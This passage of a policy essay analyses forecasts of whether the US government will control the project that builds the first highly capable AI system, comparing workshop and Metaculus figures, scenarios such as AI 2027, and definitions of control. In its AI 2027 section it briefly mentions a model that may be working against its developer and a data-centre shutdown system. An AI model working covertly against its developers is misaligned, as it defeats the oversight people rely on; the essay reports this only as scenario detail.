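| Private contractor | 9% | Firms already want to build AIR-10 and would welcome the money |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization | 4% | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | It is unpopular, but a military rival's progress could change that |

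The definitions affected these numbers too. Two participants pointed out that a consortium was more likely than the other forms partly because the category was so broad.

Participants also gave an average 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led one. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance of a project led by the military or an intelligence agency, still assuming that AIR-10 arrives in the United States by 2035. Several participants at first overlooked the condition in the military question and gave invalid answers, even though they had the definitions in writing. People who forecast from a short question title are probably more likely to make this mistake.

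The average 90% interval for the main question was 11–61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked each participant for the range in which a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would probably put the answer. The width of the interval therefore reflects how much the participants thought they might be missing.

Forecasts changed little during the workshop. Eight of the eleven participants raised their main forecast because of the historical data, but most only slightly. Participants' first answers explained about 90% of the variation in their last ones (an R² of 0.9). The average change was also small, which the R² alone doesn't show, since it would be just as high if everyone had added ten points. The intervals didn't narrow either. The two participants with the lowest forecasts became much less certain, and one widened their interval from 2–16% to 0–35%.

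The 34% is worth considering even though the participants disagreed. If eleven well-informed people couldn't settle the question in three hours, a reader's own guess is unlikely to be much better. But anyone who quotes the number should include its interval and the condition it depends on.

### Metaculus's lower figures

In 2021 Metaculus opened a question on whether the first AGI would come from a government project. The forecast was 10% in early 2025, with 90 forecasters. It was about 11% by October 2025 and still 11% a year later, with 97 forecasters, so the government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026 hardly changed it. This makes some sense, because blocking a private model doesn't bring a government-built one any closer, but it is also possible that few forecasters updated their answers.

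The 13% that Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite comes from another question, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). In July 2025, forecasters on that question gave governments a 15% chance and for-profit companies 76%.

These figures differ from the workshop's in several ways:

| | Workshop | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| System | AIR-10 | AGI, or transformative AI |
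| Condition | First developed in the US by the end of 2035 | None in the question, which can stay open for decades |
| Government | The US government | Any government |
| What counts | The government starts and stops development and acquires the model | The research group is "part of a government project" |
| Average | Mean of eleven people's forecasts | Median of all users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more |

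Using a mean instead of a median can by itself change the combined forecast, because a few high forecasts raise a mean more than a median. On a related question about a "nationalized organization", Metaculus showed a median of 12% and a mean of 14.3% for the same forecasters.

It is tempting to blame the rest of the gap on the workshop's condition. Let q be the chance that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by 2035, and r the chance of a government-led project in every other case. The overall chance is then

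0.34q + r(1 − q)

If q is 60% and r is 10%, the result is about 24%. For the result to fall to 11%, q would have to be below about a third, even if no government led a project in the other cases. Someone who thinks AIR-10 will probably arrive in the United States by 2035 can't explain the gap this way.

Most of the other differences between the questions should probably make Metaculus's figure higher than the workshop's, not lower. Being "part of a government project" sounds easier to satisfy than the start-stop-and-acquire test, and AGI is likely to come later than AIR-10, which would give governments more time to step in. Metaculus's forecasters may read "government project" narrowly, perhaps as a state laboratory, or they may think governments are less likely to get involved, but the percentages aren't enough to tell which.

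Some forecasts suggest that forecasters read the words differently. In December 2024 the "nationalized organization" question was at 12%, slightly above the 10% for a "government project" a few months later. The "government project" figure should presumably be higher, because a nationalized laboratory is presumably part of a government project and a contractor might be too. However, the difference is small, and the two groups of forecasters weren't the same. By July 2025 the separate chances that the first AGI's developer would belong to a for-profit corporation, a government project or a non-profit added up to 109%. The total could exceed 100% because forecasters were careless, or because a for-profit firm can work on a government project, which would make both answers yes.

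Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025) stood at 20% in November 2025 and 23% in June 2026. That is about twice the forecast for a government-built AGI, even though the deadline is much earlier. The forecasts are compatible because this question counts control of any US AI company or project, including one that never builds AGI.

A forecaster can also, without contradiction, expect a government to launch a large AI project in 2028 and a private company to build the first general AI system. In October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, nearly three years before the median date for the first general AI system.

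### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known predictions of government control in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, officials realise that AGI is close, that it could decide a war, and that private companies can't protect it from Chinese spies. Congress then spends trillions on chips and power, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and the core research team moves to a secure site.

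He doesn't expect this to look like literal nationalization. The government might work with the laboratories as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or it might form a joint venture with them and cloud providers.

The prediction probably passes the half-of-decisions test, because Aschenbrenner puts the government "at the helm" and wants its chain of command to decide matters such as whether to delay a training run for safety. It would probably also pass the start-stop-and-acquire test, since the military uses of the system would belong to the government. But he leaves open whether officials act years in advance or in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is already rapidly improving AI. If they wait that long, the first AIR-10 may already exist, in which case the workshop's question would resolve no even if he was right about the project.

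The ownership test is inconclusive until someone specifies the details of the arrangement. A joint venture in which officials held most of the board seats would pass, but a contract with companies that kept their civilian business probably wouldn't. On the fourth view, his prediction implies a very high degree of control.

Aschenbrenner predicted a merged national project that builds AGI. By late 2026, the government had blocked one company's models and agreed a voluntary accord with others, but officials hadn't directed any building in these cases. It would be a stretch to count these events as an early success for the prediction, but its deadline hadn't passed, so it was also too early to call it wrong.

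### The partnership in *AI 2027*

The scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, is more detailed, so its verdicts depend heavily on the date. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain:

- In late 2026 the Department of Defense gives OpenBrain a contract for cyber work, data analysis and research.
- In February 2027 the government adds security requirements to the contract, and after China steals a model it puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.
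- In August officials and the company agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres.
- In October a joint committee of company leaders and several government employees takes over management.

By October in the story, the government arguably has the control over training and deployment decisions that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe. But AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms about four times faster in March and 25 times faster by August. If this multiplier is close to the workshop's measure, the first AIR-10 arrives between those months, before the committee exists.

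At that point the government has a contract, some staff in the building and a lot of influence. It arguably also has the power to halt training, since Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the executive branch as basically the only actor that could stop the company. But it hasn't received its own copy of the model to use freely, so the workshop's question would resolve no, even though many readers would consider the scenario a clear case of government control.

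The committee also leaves it unclear whether the government controls later systems. It votes 6 to 4 on whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company, and the story has an ending for each result. The story doesn't give the number of officials among the ten members. If there were four, they couldn't pass anything without company votes. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest, which suggests its power over the company has limits.

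In the more cautious ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Company leaders and officials then share power under the President.

| View | First AIR-10, mid-2027 | After the committee, October 2027 | After the merger, cautious ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the decisions | No | Depends on the seats | Probably, at least jointly |
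| Start, stop and acquire | No, because it has no copy of its own | Unclear | Plausible, if it gets a free copy |
| Ownership and formal rights | No | No, unless officials have a majority | Depends on the terms of the merger |
| Degree | Some influence, mostly over security | Considerable | High |

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the merger "soft nationalization". Cheng and Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), use the term for a gradual series of separate measures, which fits the earlier part of the story better. If a forecast question used the phrase without defining it, some people could be predicting a merger and others a series of measures.

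The scenario's order of events is deliberate, because its publisher, the AI Futures Project, considers major government intervention unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer, according to its *About Us* page. Anyone who shares this view should expect a government to step in late, and so give government control a lower probability on the workshop's question than on a question about who controls AI a year or two later.

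### Five projects and four verdicts

Suppose the first AIR-10 could come from any of these five projects, or from a private project with no government role:

- Consortium: a US agency coordinates three private laboratories under contract. It has the final say on all eight decisions from the first section, and gets its own copy of the model.
- Copy: a firm trains the model by itself, but an industry-wide law gives the government a copy that its agencies may use freely.
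- Shares: the government holds 10% of the firm, with ordinary votes and no special rights.
- Emergency stop: a law lets the President halt any company's training run at any time, for any reason.
- Alliance: several governments own a company that runs the project. The United States has 51% of the votes, which is enough for funding, starting, stopping, intended behaviour and security. Access to weights, deployment and transfer need two-thirds.

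The table's last column gives the average directing and blocking scores across the eight decisions. For the copy, the government gets half a point each for access and deployment, because it decides them only for itself. The emergency power gets full blocking points for starting and stopping, since the President could halt a run on its first day.

| Project | Half of the decisions | Start, stop and acquire | Ownership and formal rights | Directing / blocking |
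|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Yes: final say on all eight | Yes: runs the training and has a free copy | No: the laboratories are private companies with other business | 1 / 1 |
| Copy | No: part of two decisions | No: no say over training | No: a law for a whole industry isn't control of one firm | 0.13 / 0 |
| Shares | No: can't decide anything alone | No: meets neither condition | No: no majority or special rights | 0 / 0 |
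| Emergency stop | No: only one kind of decision | No: receives no model | No: again a law for the whole industry | 0 / 0.25 |
| Alliance | Yes: passes five of eight alone | No: needs allies to deploy the model | Yes: a majority sets the company's policy | 0.63 / 1 |

Small changes to the projects can reverse these results. If the agency put the consortium into a new company and appointed most of its board, the project would meet the ownership test. If the law on copies allowed officials only to test the model, the government wouldn't have acquired it in the relevant sense. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a fictional law of this type, under which companies give the Department of Energy their model weights for national security evaluations.

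Suppose a forecaster gives the consortium a 10% chance, the copy 15%, the shares 20%, the emergency stop 15%, the alliance 5%, and a private project with no government role the other 35%. These numbers are invented, and only one of the six outcomes can happen.

| What counts as control | Projects included | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the decisions | Consortium, alliance | 15% |
| Start, stop and acquire | Consortium | 10% |
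| Ownership and formal rights | Alliance | 5% |
| Any directing or blocking power | All except the shares | 45% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, but the answer ranges from 5% to 45%. No project meets both the second and third definitions, so two people could both forecast 10% and expect completely different things to happen.

The fourth view would normally report an expected score instead of counting any power at all as control. Here the expected score is 0.15 for directing and 0.19 for blocking. The directing score equals the 15% in the first row, but it is an average amount of power, and part of it comes from cases where the government has very little.

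The totals depend quite a bit on the assumption that only one of these arrangements can happen. Congress might pass the emergency power and the law on copies together. If there were a 15% chance of a project under both laws, and no chance of one under either law alone, the start-stop-and-acquire total would rise from 10% to 25% on the lenient reading, which accepts a power to stop without a power to start. It would stay at 10% on the strict reading.

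### A model forecast question

Some existing forecasting questions define control, though not always well. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the question *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030?* requires control that is "dominant" but not complete. That is close to ordinary usage, but it leaves nearly all the hard cases to whoever resolves the question.

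Manifold's question *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* is more specific. Its definition of control includes the power to override the company's leaders on core decisions, development or deployment. Someone could argue that the Commerce Department did this when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, although few people would say it had seized the company. This problem arises because "override" covers both ordering a release and blocking one.

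Another option is to define government control by the amount of money involved. In Manifold's market on a public AI "Manhattan Project", a single government investment of $10 billion or more qualifies, as does the nationalization of a laboratory worth that much. Spending is easier to check than decisions, but a government can spend $10 billion on a project and leave all the decisions to a contractor.

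A better question might read: "If an AIR-10 system is first developed anywhere in the world by 31 December 2035, will the US government have directed the project that built it?" These rules would go with it:

1. Decisions. There are five: starting training runs, stopping them, setting the model's intended behaviour, deploying the model, and choosing who gets a copy of the weights. The answer is yes if the US government directs at least three, including deployment.
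2. Directing. The government directs a decision if existing laws, contracts or voting rules let it get the outcome it wants over everyone else's objections. It doesn't have to have used the power. For deployment, free use of its own copy is enough.
3. Stage. The project runs from the start of the final training effort until the system reaches the AIR-10 threshold. The government must have held its powers over training and behaviour for at least half of that time, and its powers over deployment and copies when the system reaches the threshold. Later takeovers don't count.
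4. Vetoes. A power to prevent something doesn't count as directing, except that ending a training run counts for the decision on stopping. Conditions that a firm accepts in return for approval don't count either.
5. Allies. Other governments' votes don't count as American votes. If a decision goes to a vote, the United States directs it only if it can win alone.
6. Evidence. Five judges, chosen before the forecasts open, decide by majority from laws, official orders, contracts, company filings, court records and reliable news reports. They publish their reasons. If AIR-10 doesn't arrive in time, or the judges can't establish who held the powers within two years, the question lapses.

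The last rule differs from the one in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which has a useful list of evidence but resolves no if the answer is still unclear 30 days after the deadline. An automatic no would bias the results, because a secret military project is one of the most likely forms of strong government control and also one of the hardest to document. Letting the question lapse avoids a false answer, but some bias remains because secret projects would still be missing from the record.

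Relying on judges also takes a lot of work, because five people would need to read many contracts. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council" for questions that need a subjective judgment, and points out that someone has to be willing to do the work.

With the invented probabilities above, this question gets 10%, because only the consortium passes. The alliance fails because the United States can't deploy the model alone. Two companion questions would cover what the main one leaves out: whether the US government could block at least three of the decisions, including deployment, and whether any group of governments jointly directed the project. Both would get 15%, because the alliance passes each.

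The rule on conditions is the easiest to criticise, because it does not count what a government gains by attaching conditions to its approval, as happened in 2026. Awarding half-points would be more accurate, but the judges would have to decide how much each condition was worth.

### Which policies need which forecast

The value of some work depends on how likely one kind of control is. For example, other things being equal, the expected value of the safeguards in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is proportional to the probability that the US government runs the project. A funder who used 11% instead of 34% would value this work about a third as much, perhaps only because the two numbers describe different things. The workshop's own interval makes an even larger difference, because 61% is more than five times 11%.

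The workshop's 34% forecast leaves out models that the government buys, demands or seizes after training, so it is a poor guide for anyone worried about officials misusing advanced AI. Laws on surveillance or military use of AI should depend on the chance that the government gets a freely usable copy by any route, which must be at least as high as the workshop's figure.

Rules on when officials may withdraw a model, and how a company can appeal, concern blocking power. They are worth writing even if a government-led project is very unlikely, because the US government has already used this power. Plans to share AI profits with the public depend on ownership, though a non-voting stake might be enough. An ally deciding whether to contribute money or computing power should care most about which decisions it could block, and whether its veto would hold in a serious disagreement.

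Other work is useful under almost any definition. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the example of protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, which helps whether a company or the government is in charge. They also worry that confident claims about a coming government project could lead other countries to start their own. A foreign government is unlikely to check which definition a headline used, so people who publish a high estimate should state the definition next to it.
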